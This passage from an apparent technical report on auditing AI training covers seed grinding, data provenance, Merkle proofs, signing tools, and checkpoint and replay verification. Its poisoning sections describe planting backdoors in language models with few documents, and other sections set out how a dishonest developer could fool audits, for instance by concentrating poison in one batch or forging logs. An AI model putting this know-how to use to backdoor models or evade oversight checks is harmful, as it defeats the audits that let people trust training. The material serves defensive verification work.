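The scheme guarantees the right order of steps without a beacon or a timestamp, because the seed can't exist before the data. But the developer can compute the seed before anyone else sees it and, if it doesn't like the result, change r to get a different seed.

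### How far seed grinding can go

A 32-bit number has 4,294,967,296 possible values. Because r comes at the end of the list, the developer hashes all the records only once, and trying each further value of r takes one short hash. The developer can score each seed on anything that is quick to compute, such as where certain documents land in the shuffle. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of the 4.3 billion scores lies about 6.3 standard deviations above the average.

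A developer might want ten particular documents to come as late as possible in training, when they may influence the model most. The chance that all ten fall in the last 11% of a random order is about one in 4.3 billion. There are about 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds, so one suitable seed should exist. If shuffling a million documents takes ten milliseconds, trying every seed would take about 500 days on one processor core, or one day on 500 cores.

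| Free bits | Candidate seeds | Best score, in standard deviations above average | Part of the order that can hold all ten documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | No choice |
| 4 | 16 | 1.8 | Last 76% |
| 8 | 256 | 2.8 | Last 57% |
| 16 | 65,536 | 4.3 | Last 33% |
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 6.3 | Last 11% |

Grinding has much less effect on large groups of documents. For a group of 1,000, trying 4.3 billion seeds and keeping the best one moves the documents' average position only from the middle of the order to about 56% of the way through.

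The developer can't train a model with each of the 4.3 billion seeds to find the best one, but it may find a score that takes little compute and partly predicts a model's final quality. If the score has a correlation of 0.3 with final quality, the seed with the best score would on average produce a model 1.9 standard deviations better than a random seed would. That is about as good as the best of twenty full training runs, but it takes only the compute for one run and the search.

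Reducing the free bits would help only if the developer had no other way to change the seed. Even without r, the developer could change it by swapping two records in the list. Requiring the records to be sorted by their hashes would prevent that, but the developer could still leave out a record. With a million records, there are a million ways to leave out one and about 500 billion ways to leave out two.

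The best remedy is to replace r with a beacon pulse that appears after the developer has committed to the list of hashes. The developer then can't compute any candidate seed while it can still change the data. It could, however, register many slightly different commitments and later show only the one with the best seed. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that, in their sampling task, a holder with 10 bad items out of 1,000 escapes detection 35% of the time if the auditor sees a random 100. With five secret attempts, it escapes 88% of the time.

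In their solution, the auditor and the data holder agree on a name for the audit in advance, and each server accepts only one commitment under that name. After the draw, the auditor asks all the servers what they registered, so the holder can't abandon an unfavourable draw and blame a faulty server. This doesn't protect anyone who accepts results without checking the name, so the auditor also has to know which organisation a signing key belongs to.

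### Restarting a run without a free choice

Developers have good reasons to restart training, such as crashes, wrong settings, or a spike in the error like the one the K2 Team saw. Resuming from a checkpoint usually needs no new seed, because a counter-based generator can continue from the same place. But if the spike returns each time, the developer may reasonably want a different data order.

Each time the developer restarts a run, it should derive the seed from a new pulse and name that pulse in a public log, along with the reason for the restart. If the seeds for all numbered attempts came from one pulse, the developer could compute the seeds for attempts 1 to 1,000 at once, pick attempt 37 and invent 36 crashes. The developer should also keep the checkpoints of the abandoned attempt, so that an auditor can replay the last steps before a reported spike and see whether it happened. A developer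 who stops runs because it dislikes their seeds can get a new seed only through another visible restart, so it will leave a long list of failures. Picking the best of three logged attempts gains 0.85 standard deviations on average, and the auditor can allow for that.

Strict rules also penalize honest failures. Under Karamuk and colleagues' rule, a fault at one required server fails the whole audit. In one of their tests, which took the current round from a public relay that often lagged, all three servers accepted only 39 of 70 commitments. Drawing from a later round leaves more time for delivery, and an hour's wait would hardly matter in a training run that lasts weeks.

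### Choosing the best seeds for a published result

Researchers can gain the same advantage without intending to cheat. Someone who repeats disappointing runs and stops when the result looks right is selecting seeds, even if every published number is correct. Replaying the published run will not reveal the discarded runs.

*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* simulates the deliberate selection of favorable seeds, which it calls seed hacking. The simulation draws ten runs at random from 500 runs of a fine-tuning task on CIFAR-10, keeps the best three as the results of a supposed new method, and repeats this 1,000 times. If scores follow a bell curve, the average of the best three out of ten is about 1.07 standard deviations above the true average. If accuracy also varies between seeds with a standard deviation of half a point, a method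 no better than its rival would appear to beat it by about half a point, and its three results would look more consistent than they should.

A researcher can prevent this by declaring the number of runs in advance, taking their seeds from a later beacon pulse and reporting every result. Reporting every result is a large improvement even without the other two steps, and it requires no extra training. It lets readers judge the spread, whereas if they see only the best three results, they have to guess how many runs there were.

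### Streamed data and reinforcement learning

When training data keeps arriving, Choi and colleagues compute a new seed from each new dataset before training on it. Each dataset has to be large enough that the developer can't search for a particular order. Twelve records have about 479 million orders, so trying 4.3 billion values of r would almost certainly produce any order the developer wanted. Thirty-five records have more than 10⁴⁰ orders, far too many to search. But the developer could still grind for a merely favourable order in a dataset of any size, and it already knows the current weights when it selects the next dataset. A beacon pulse for each dataset would stop the grinding, but the developer could still select data based on the weights.

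Choi and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work, because it produces data during training and the developer can't hash that data in advance. A beacon could still supply the seed for the starting weights, the order of the tasks and the random choice of each word the model writes. An auditor with the same weights, software and reproducible arithmetic could then regenerate the model's actions. However, the seed doesn't determine the replies of a search engine or another outside program. The developer would have to record those replies and could alter them before handing over the record.

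## Records of where training data came from

A commitment fixes a developer's data before the seed appears, but an auditor can't learn from the hash where the data came from or who could have altered it on the way. For that, the auditor needs provenance records, which are signed statements of where a file came from and what people did to it. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 95 publications on the subject, describes the life cycle of training data as still opaque.

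### One web page on its way to a batch

A crawler, a program that automatically downloads web pages, might fetch a bicycle forum page where somebody asks about squeaking brakes. Several other programs then process the page before a model is trained on it.

| Step | What happens to the page | What to record | Who can sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching | A crawler downloads it | Address, date and time, licence or terms of use, the site's rules for crawlers that day, hash of the raw bytes | The crawl's operator |
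| Extraction | A program strips menus and code and keeps the text | Program and version, hash before and after | Whoever ran the program |
| Filtering | Programs drop duplicates, other languages and poor text | Each rule, its version and threshold, the page's scores, lists of pages kept and dropped | Whoever ran the filters |
| Mixing | The page joins a dataset that supplies a chosen share of the training text | Dataset version, share, who approved any exception | The data team |
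| Batching | A program turns the text into tokens, shuffles it and cuts it into windows | Hash of the tokenising program, seed, window and batch numbers | The training team |

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar minimum for pre-training data, plus a log of who approved exceptions for particular sources. The lists of dropped pages matter because a developer can shape a model by choosing what to leave out. For synthetic text, the first row should instead record the model that generated it, including its version, along with the prompt and the seed.

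Storage is a minor obstacle. At 500 bytes per page, the records for a billion pages would take 500 gigabytes, while the pages themselves, at 4,000 characters each, would take about 4 terabytes. It is harder to verify the stage at which programs collect, clean and transform the raw data, and Balan and colleagues found that existing pipelines can't fully do so.

### Proving that one document belongs to a billion

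If a developer publishes a single hash of the whole corpus, an auditor needs the whole corpus to check it. A Merkle tree lets the auditor check one document at a time.

Suppose there are eight documents. The developer hashes each one to get h₁ to h₈, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. That gives four hashes, then two, then one, the root. The developer publishes only the root. To prove that document 3 is in the set, it hands over the document and three hashes: h₄, the hash h₁₂ of the first pair, and the hash h₅₆₇₈ of the whole right half. The auditor computes

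h₃ = H(document 3)

h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

root = H(h₁₂₃₄ ‖ h₅₆₇₈)

and compares the result with the published root. To pass off a different document, the developer would need two inputs with the same hash.

Every doubling of the set adds one hash to the proof. Since 2³⁰ is 1,073,741,824, a tree of 30 levels has room for a billion documents. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, so the proof takes 30 × 32 = 960 bytes. The full list of hashes would take 32 gigabytes. (The program should also put a different marker in front of documents and of joined hashes. Otherwise somebody could present the 64 bytes h₃ ‖ h₄ as if they were a document.)

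If the documents are sorted by hash, a developer can also prove that a text is absent. When the hash of a test question falls between those of two neighbouring documents, two 960-byte proofs show that the documents are adjacent in the sorted list, so the question is not in it. Someone first has to read all the hashes once to confirm that they are in order. The proof rules out only exact copies of the question.

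Merkle trees can link the rows of the table too. If the developer publishes one root for the pages before filtering and another for the pages after it, an auditor with access to both sets can rerun the filters and check whether the same pages come out. This takes far less computing than training, so the auditor can check every page at this stage instead of a sample. At 500 megabytes per second, one processor core can hash 4 terabytes in a little over two hours, though running the filters takes longer.

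### Signing tools and how far they reach

In the Google paper *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (2024), Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues noted that the model-sharing site Hugging Face let people sign their uploads but that few did, probably because managing keys is laborious. Sigstore, a free signing service, removes most of this work. The signer logs in with an ordinary account, receives a certificate that expires within minutes, and signs. A public log, structured as a Merkle tree, records each signature.

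Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a library that signs models this way, made with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), NVIDIA and HiddenLayer. Google (2025) described the library that April and named datasets as a future goal. In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) set out the file format. A file in this format contains a list of files, each with its hash, and one signature over the whole list. The list may include datasets, but fields for the sources of the training data were only planned.

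NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its large model catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Signing datasets is less mature. In the conference talk *From Model to Trust*, Maruseac (2025) presented it as the next step, one that would let a company look up every model trained on a dataset that turned out to be poisoned. The package page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, still classed the library as alpha software.

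Two older tools cover the process as well as the files. in-toto is a format for signed statements that a certain output came from certain inputs by a certain process. In April 2025 it reached the highest maturity grade of its host, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how hard such a statement is to forge. At its first level for software builds, the statement only has to exist. At the second, the service that runs the build signs it, and at the third, the people who start a build can't reach the signing key. An employee would struggle to forge a record at the third level, but a developer that owns the build service would not.

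As Chaudhuri and colleagues explain, a bill of materials lists what went into a product, while signed provenance also records how the product was made. The two main bill-of-materials formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have had entries for models and datasets since 2023 and 2024 respectively. An entry that gives a dataset's name without its hash doesn't identify the exact contents, since the publisher may change the files and keep the name.

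C2PA is a standard for attaching signed origin data to pictures and other media. Balan and colleagues describe how some cameras, and image generators such as Adobe Firefly, add a signed list of who made a picture, when, how, and from which earlier pictures. The list can also state whether the owner allows AI training. A hash ties the list to the exact picture, so cropping or resizing breaks the link, and an editing program has to sign the new version. Training pipelines routinely resize pictures, so they have to check the list when a picture arrives. Plain text copied from a web page carries no such list.

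The Data & Trust Alliance, a business consortium, has published a common set of fields for recording a dataset's source, history and permitted uses, and the standards body OASIS is continuing that work. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*. This voluntary guidance recommends hashes, quantum-resistant digital signatures, and a signed log of changes that only allows new entries to be added.

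### What a valid signature proves

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) distinguishes integrity claims (this model has this hash), provenance claims (this process made it from these inputs) and property claims (it has this test score). A signature prevents anyone from altering these claims without detection, but it doesn't show that they are true.

Suppose the developer signs the Merkle root of a billion documents on 1 May, and in December the auditor recomputes the root from the stored files and gets the same value. The match is strong evidence that nobody has changed, added or removed a document since the signing, and it doesn't depend on trusting the storage company or the network.

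The auditor still doesn't know whether the brake page was harmless, because a poisoned page also has a valid hash, or whether it came from the forum, because the developer could have written it in April and signed it in May. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, can help here because it publishes regular archives of the web. If a page's hash matches an archived copy, the page existed on the date the archive recorded. Finally, matching hashes are no evidence that the training program read these files and nothing else. For that, the auditor needs evidence from the run itself, such as its checkpoints.

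The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing models as early as possible, since an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication. It also argues that an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to compromise both the system that makes the file and the system that signs it, but a dishonest developer already runs both. If a signer makes false claims, the coalition's remedy is for users to stop trusting that signer, which works only if someone discovers that the claims are false.

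### How accurate existing records are

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, has checked what publishers declare about their datasets. Its first audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), covered 1,858 datasets used for fine-tuning. More than 70% of them had no stated licence on the hosting sites GitHub and Hugging Face. The team traced each dataset back through papers, websites and code repositories, and cut that share to 30%. Of the licences that Hugging Face did show and the team analysed, 66% belonged in a different category of permitted use, often a stricter one.

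*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to nearly 4,000 datasets. By token count, 21% of the text had a licence that ruled out commercial use, but 99.8% had a non-commercial restriction somewhere among its sources, often because some of it was written by a model whose terms forbid competing uses. The two figures were 26% and 78% for speech, and 33% and 99% for video. Which of these restrictions a developer must obey is an open legal question, and the paper takes no position on it. A record that shows only the last licence in the chain leaves out most of what a lawyer would want to know, and signing it does not add the missing information.

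Permissions also change. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 web domains behind three widely used text collections. Website owners state their wishes to crawlers in a file called robots.txt, which has no legal force. In the largest sources, the share of text from sites that fully blocked at least one AI organisation's crawler rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in the year to April 2024. For news sites it rose from 3% to nearly 45%. Sites' terms of use also often conflicted with their robots.txt files. In C4, one of the three collections, terms of use restricted crawling for 45% of the text, while robots.txt fully blocked only about 5%.

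C4 dates from April 2019, before nearly all of these refusals. A record must therefore include the date C4's makers fetched a page to show whether they respected the site's wishes.

### Pages that change after somebody lists them

Many picture datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that an attacker can buy an expired domain on such a list and serve different pictures from it. They estimated that $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset, or about 40,000 pictures. In a simulated attack on a private copy, replacing 1,000 pictures was enough to make a model misclassify one chosen picture 60% of the time.

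The team bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and counted requests to them to find out whether anyone still used these lists. In six months, they identified more than 800 complete downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs that someone had already done this and found none.

The defence is to publish a hash of every picture along with its address. Six of the datasets now do this, and the team added a hash check to the most popular download program. The check stops the attack, but it also rejects many harmless pictures. Of 3.3 million pictures in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those still matched their original hashes. Somebody had resized, recompressed or replaced the other 1.8 million. A hash that ignores small changes would keep more of them, but attackers can craft pictures to get past it.

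Hashes don't help against the team's second attack. Wikipedia publishes copies of itself on a fixed schedule, and its programs copy the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article shortly before a program reaches it. An editor may undo the change within the hour, but the published copy keeps it, and the hash of that copy would be correct. Carlini and colleagues estimated, without making any edits, that an attacker could have got changes into 6.5% of English articles this way. They suggested that Wikipedia hold each copy back for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it.

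### How few documents are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, from 2025, tested whether poisoning gets harder as the training data grows. The team pre-trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran each combination with three seeds, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document trained the model to produce gibberish after a specific phrase.

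The attack worked on every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents. In fine-tuning too, the number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack's success, even as the number of clean examples varied from 1,000 to 100,000.

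The figure of 250 applies to a very simple behaviour. The team didn't test whether the backdoor survives the fine-tuning that turns a pre-trained model into a product, and in a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened it.

Later work suggests that more useful attacks need more documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the pre-training data of models with up to 4 billion weights, then trained the models on clean data only to operate a computer. The backdoor survived and was stronger in larger models. But when they cut the poison from 0.1% of the data to 2,500 documents, the share of test prompts that triggered the backdoor fell from 20.0% to 1.4%, even with 32 tries at each prompt. They ran the smaller dose only once.

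Getting documents into the data is also harder than writing them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulated what happens to text that an attacker posts as website comments. Of 181,857 archived pages, 3.4% had a comment section. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and filters for format, language and quality passed 5.5% of the remaining pages. Together these rates mean that about 0.13% of attempts succeed, so an attacker who wants 250 documents in the final corpus has to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. The filters did little to single out poison, since pages with ordinary comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%.

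Graf and colleagues also found that fine-tuning erased more of the effect in larger models, the opposite of the trend Hu and colleagues found. The two teams planted different behaviours (a preference for one brand over another, and a fixed action) and fine-tuned differently, so each trend may hold for its own kind of attack, but neither is good evidence about models a hundred times larger.

### Why spot checks fail

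Suppose an auditor draws a million documents at random from a billion and reads them all, and 250 of the billion are poisoned. Each poisoned document has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the sample. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22.

The auditor would find none of the poisoned documents 78% of the time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would need to check about 12 million documents, assuming they recognise every poisoned document they read. If they recognised only half, they would need to check about 24 million.

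Finding one poisoned document doesn't remove the others either. In the gibberish experiments, 100 poisoned documents were too few to work, so removing 150 of the 250 would have been enough. An auditor reading at random would have to get through 600 million documents to find that many. An automatic filter could do it with much less effort. False alarms hardly matter in pre-training, because a developer can discard a million good documents out of a billion without noticing. But the attacker can respond by planting more. If the filter catches 90% of the poison, the attacker needs 2,500 documents instead of 250, which by Graf and colleagues' estimate means trying 1.9 million pages.

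Hu and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the origin of pre-training data as part of a model's security. Records of origin narrow the search for poisoned data, because poison from one attacker may share a website, fetch date or supplier, and an auditor can sort a billion records by these fields in minutes. Once someone finds a bad source, the records also show which datasets and batches contain it. An attacker who spreads poisoned comments over thousands of unrelated sites leaves much less of a pattern.

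### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and older models have until August 2027. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

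In the Commission's July 2025 template, developers name the large public datasets they used, describe other sources such as licensed, user and synthetic data, and list the top 10% of crawled domains by amount of text. Small companies may list fewer domains. Developers don't have to list individual documents or hashes. The bicycle forum would probably fall outside the top 10%, and a poisoned comment on it would not appear anywhere in the completed template. The Act also requires most providers to keep technical documentation on where their data came from and how they filtered it, which the Commission's AI Office can request. Regulators can therefore see more than the public can, but they still rely on the developer's own account.

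California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level description of their training datasets since January 2026. The description includes the datasets' sources or owners, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them. The law doesn't provide for anyone to check the description.

The laws that cover training data rely on the developer's own description of it. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the Illinois law concerns the risks of the most powerful models, and these laws mainly require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. An auditor would probably examine the training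 data only if the developer's framework made a promise about it.

The EU's template could narrow this gap by also asking for the Merkle root of the training data, which would add 32 bytes to the summary and reveal no trade secrets. The developer could still leave files out of the tree, but it could no longer change its list after a complaint.

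## Checking a claimed run from its checkpoints and by replay

Checkpoints are better evidence of what the training program read than a signed list of files, because each checkpoint must result from training the previous one on the declared data. An auditor can look for traces of that data in the checkpoints and replay some of the training steps between them.

### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

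Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that whoever trains a model should keep a log of the work. It would help settle disputes over ownership, because a thief who copies the finished weights has no log. The log contains checkpoints, the data used between them, signatures of that data, and the settings. The auditor loads the checkpoint W from step t, repeats the next k steps and gets weights W′. The log passes if

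d(Wₜ₊ₖ, W′ₜ₊ₖ) < δ,

where d is a distance between two sets of weights and δ is a tolerance. The tolerance is needed because an honest replay on another chip gives slightly different weights.

Forgers exploited both the tolerance and their freedom to choose the data. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) states that a forged log should require more resources to make than an honest one, and presents attacks that violate this rule. One attack chose starting weights close to the stolen ones and declared them random. Another added a little noise to ordinary examples to steer the updates. Choi and colleagues later designed their data-derived seed to stop both attacks. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes that several different checkpoints can fall within the same tolerance. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes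 swapping data points for others that produce almost the same updates.

The one-weight model used earlier to explain data order illustrates such a swap. When the weight is 0, an example with x = 1 and y = 2 has a gradient of −2, and so does an example with x = 2 and y = 1. A developer can train on either one and declare the other, and the replayed result will match to the last digit. Exact matches are rare in a model with millions of weights, but a check that allows a tolerance also accepts near matches.

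*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that fixing these weaknesses properly will take a better understanding of optimisation.

### Traces of the data in the checkpoints

Proof-of-learning only has to stop a forger who wants to spend less than the original training cost. Choi and colleagues set a harder goal, since a developer that lies about its data may be willing to spend a great deal on the lie. Their main test relies on the fact that a model briefly predicts text it has just read better than text it has never seen. They measure this as

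M(d, W) = average error of W on held-out documents − error of W on d,

where d is a document and W is a checkpoint. Suppose a model's average error on held-out documents is 3.30 and its error on d is 3.22. Then M is 0.08. If M was 0.01 at the previous checkpoint, it has jumped by 0.07, which suggests that the model read d in between.

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps of 491,520 tokens. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, dividing the run into 18 segments. On average, the model's memory of each segment was strongest at the checkpoint immediately after it. When they compared the checkpoints with a false data order, the pattern disappeared. The pattern also appeared in published checkpoints of the Pythia models. It was clearer in the larger models but weakened towards the end of training, when the updates get smaller.

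An auditor can use this to test a claimed order by sampling documents from a segment and counting how many jumped by more than the median training document. If the developer invented the order, about half will have done so, and the probability that 65 or more out of 100 did is about 0.2%.

The tests take little computation because the auditor only measures errors and doesn't update any weights. For each segment, the auditor needs four sets of measurements, each on 1% of the data. Measuring an error takes about a third of the computation of a training step, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓, about 1.3% of the computation used in the original training. Replaying suspicious segments takes additional computation. For a replay, the auditor divides the distance between the replayed and the claimed checkpoint by the average distance the weights moved during the segment, and rejects the segment if the result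 is too large.

Choi and colleagues simulated four kinds of false transcript.

| False claim | Simulation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs glued together | The transcript switched to a different GPT-2 run after the ninth checkpoint | A sudden jump in the weights, and no memory of the earlier segments after it |
| Interpolated checkpoints | After the fifth checkpoint, the rest lay on a straight line to the final weights | No peak in memory at the invented checkpoints |
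| Undeclared data added | One segment had 50% more web text, or 5% more text in the form of computer code | An unusually large change in the weights, then a mismatch on replay |
| Declared data left out | The developer skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment | Too many documents without a jump |

Gluing lets a developer hide the early part of a run, including any data it used there. Interpolation hides the jump that gluing leaves, and in the simulation it also kept the model's error on held-out text looking normal. But the interpolated checkpoints had not been trained on the declared data, so the memory test could detect them using only 1% of the documents.

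To estimate how much of a segment's data the developer skipped, the auditor finds the jump size below which the lowest tenth of held-out documents fall, and measures the share of the segment's documents below that threshold. Skipped documents behave like held-out ones, so if the developer skipped half of the segment, a tenth of that half falls below the threshold, along with almost none of the other half. That is about 5% of the segment, and dividing 5% by 10% gives an estimate of one half. The estimate is an upper limit, since some documents the model did read will also fall below the threshold. A high value is a reason to replay the segment, but doesn't by itself prove that the developer skipped anything.

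Undeclared data is difficult to detect. The memory test missed it because the auditor can't measure the model's memory of documents the auditor doesn't know about. The auditor has to notice the unusual change in the weights or happen to replay the right segment. A developer can hide that change by leaving out an equal amount of declared data, and then the auditor depends on the test for missing data to flag the segment.

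The smallest addition in the experiment, 5% of a segment, was about 25 million tokens. The 250 poisoned documents that planted a backdoor in a model with 13 billion weights came to roughly 420,000 tokens, about a sixtieth of that. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors or small uses of copyrighted text. It also misses small direct edits to the weights, which can plant a backdoor, and might miss larger changes if the developer temporarily used a lower learning rate than it reported. The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

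### How many steps to replay

Replay doesn't depend on the model's memory, and it detects undeclared data in any segment the auditor happens to choose. The arithmetic is the same as for spot checks of documents. If the auditor checks each step with probability p, and k steps are false, the probability of detecting at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 1%, the chance of detection is 1% for k = 1, 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ or 63% for k = 100, and 99% for k = 460. If the developer falsifies only one step, the auditor would have to replay 99% of the run to have a 99% chance of detecting it.

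Checking 1% of the steps would detect the 250 poisoned documents 92% of the time if they were spread over 250 steps, but less than 10% of the time if they were packed into ten. In the largest K2-Horizon run, all 250 would fit easily into one batch. The poisoning experiments scattered the documents through the training data, so they aren't evidence that putting them all in one batch would work, but concentrating them would help a developer avoid detection.

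If the auditor can only start from saved checkpoints and picks whole segments of 1,000 steps, k in the formula must be the number of false segments. A segment with 460 false steps adds only one to k.

The developer must also not know which steps the auditor will check. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, describe a protocol in which a company that fine-tunes a model for a client first seals its records with a hash. The next pulse of the drand beacon then determines which steps the client checks. If the client checks 10 steps out of 200, it detects one false step 5% of the time, five false steps 23% of the time and ten 41% of the time. In a test on a model with 7 billion weights, the prototype caught a false report about the size of an update. (The prototype drew its random numbers locally instead of using the beacon.)

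Xia and colleagues also tried checking steps with unusual errors or unusually large updates more often. On the 7-billion-weight model, the group of unusual steps contained 9 of 15 steps with a wrong learning rate but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. On a smaller model, the method shortened the audit by 49% and 67% in two tests with wrong learning rates, but lengthened it by 38% when none of the skipped updates looked unusual. These comparisons used sample sizes calculated from knowledge of the cheating, which a real auditor wouldn't have. A dishonest developer can also report smooth figures to keep its false steps out of the unusual group, so the auditor should always pick some steps purely at random.

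### Why honest replays disagree

A replay can expose a false step only if the auditor can tell that step from an ordinary difference between chips. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh show that the order of addition can change a result. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in that order gives 0.20000000, but adding 0.1 and 0.2 first and then subtracting 0.1 gives 0.20000002.

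Graphics chips add in different orders because they split each large sum among different numbers of small processors and because memory access times vary. Every later step starts from the slightly different weights, so the difference grows. Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image network, on three types of NVIDIA chip with the same software and seed. The three models scored between 89.9% and 90.7% on the test pictures and gave visibly different probabilities for the same picture.

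### Replaying to the last bit

To make the replay exact, Srivastava and colleagues have the developer calculate in 64-bit arithmetic and round each layer's result to 32 bits. Differences between chips are usually in the last few digits, so rounding removes them. This fails when two results lie on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, if one chip gets 0.12499 and another gets 0.12501, rounding to two decimal places gives 0.12 and 0.13.

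The developer therefore logs which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way. But always copying the developer's direction can create a mismatch. For example, if the developer gets 0.11999 and rounds up to 0.12, an auditor that gets 0.12001 and also rounds up will end at 0.13. The developer therefore logs a direction only when its result is close enough to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, and otherwise tells the auditor to round normally.

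With this method, the auditor's weights matched the developer's exactly on every pairing of the three chips, both for ResNet-50 trained from scratch and for a fine-tuned GPT-2. Training took the developer 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the replay took the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 roundings per step.

The log is much larger than those few corrections because the developer can't tell in advance which corrections the auditor will need. For GPT-2 it took about 20 megabytes per step, compared with 2.78 gigabytes for saving the weights at every step. However, each of those steps processed only 512 tokens. If the log grows in proportion to the text, Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run of 8.8 billion tokens would need a log of roughly 340 terabytes.

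When replay reproduces weights exactly, a developer and an auditor can easily find where they first disagree. Both hash their checkpoints and arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree. If the roots match, every checkpoint matches. If not, they compare the two hashes below the root, follow the earliest branch that differs, and repeat. With 1,024 checkpoints, they need ten rounds to find the last checkpoint on which they agree and the first on which they don't. A judge then only has to repeat the training between those two. The procedure also protects an honest developer from a false accusation.

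However, the auditor has to train the whole model again. Srivastava and colleagues intend the method for clients who already suspect something. A client can hire several auditors, and only one of them has to be honest.

The rounding log gives the developer a small new way to influence the result. A developer that knows which chip the auditor will use can predict which roundings the auditor will copy and choose their directions. With twenty such choices, it can select from about a million versions of the weights. Srivastava and colleagues argue that these versions differ far less than models trained with different data orders do, so a client that would accept any random data order has little reason to worry. They leave a full analysis to later work.

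### Allowing for differences between chips

*OVIG*, like proof-of-learning, lets the replay differ slightly from the original run, but it compares gradients instead of weights. A company that fine-tunes a model for a client saves a checkpoint at the end of every interval, for example every 2,000 steps, and commits to all the checkpoints. A committee then replays a random selection of intervals. For each interval, it computes the gradient at its own final weights and at the company's, using the same batch, and measures how much the two gradients differ.

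The limits on these differences come from honest runs on ten types of graphics chip. There are separate limits for the median difference, the 90th percentile and so on, because a single overall distance can hide a large change to a few weights among millions of tiny changes. The team sets each limit at three times the value from the honest runs to leave a margin.

It then tried several kinds of cheating, such as dropping a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient and changing one word of the input. The check detected all of them in the intervals the committee replayed. Without the extra margin, the check rejected at most 0.433% of honest steps.

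In the more demanding test, the cheat knew the limits and added to each gradient a small push towards a chosen wrong answer, as strong as the check would allow. With no check, this changed 86% of the targeted answers of Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. The figure was the same under a version of Choi and colleagues' memory test. A proof-of-learning check on the distance between weights stopped the attack when the check covered single steps, but the attack always succeeded when the intervals were 2,000 steps long. The gradient check stopped it at every interval length. The OVIG team built its own simplified versions of the rival checks, so the comparison is better evidence about the kinds of measurement than about the complete systems.

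When a committee of five checked 5% of the intervals, the audit added 14.3% to the computation. Long intervals cut the storage from about 91 terabytes to 46 gigabytes. But these figures come from a run that adjusted only 25 million of the model's 4 billion weights, and they leave out the work of setting the limits. The method doesn't cover attacks on the optimiser state (running averages of past gradients that many training programs keep), and it works only if most of the committee is honest.

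OVIG compensates for the low chance of detection by requiring the company to pay a deposit, which it loses if the committee rejects any interval. In the paper's example, the deposit is about $2,436 if the committee checks 1% of the intervals and $256 if it checks 10%. A deposit can deter a company from cheating to save money, but it would be a weak deterrent to one that valued a hidden backdoor at far more than the deposit.

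### Training Witnesses

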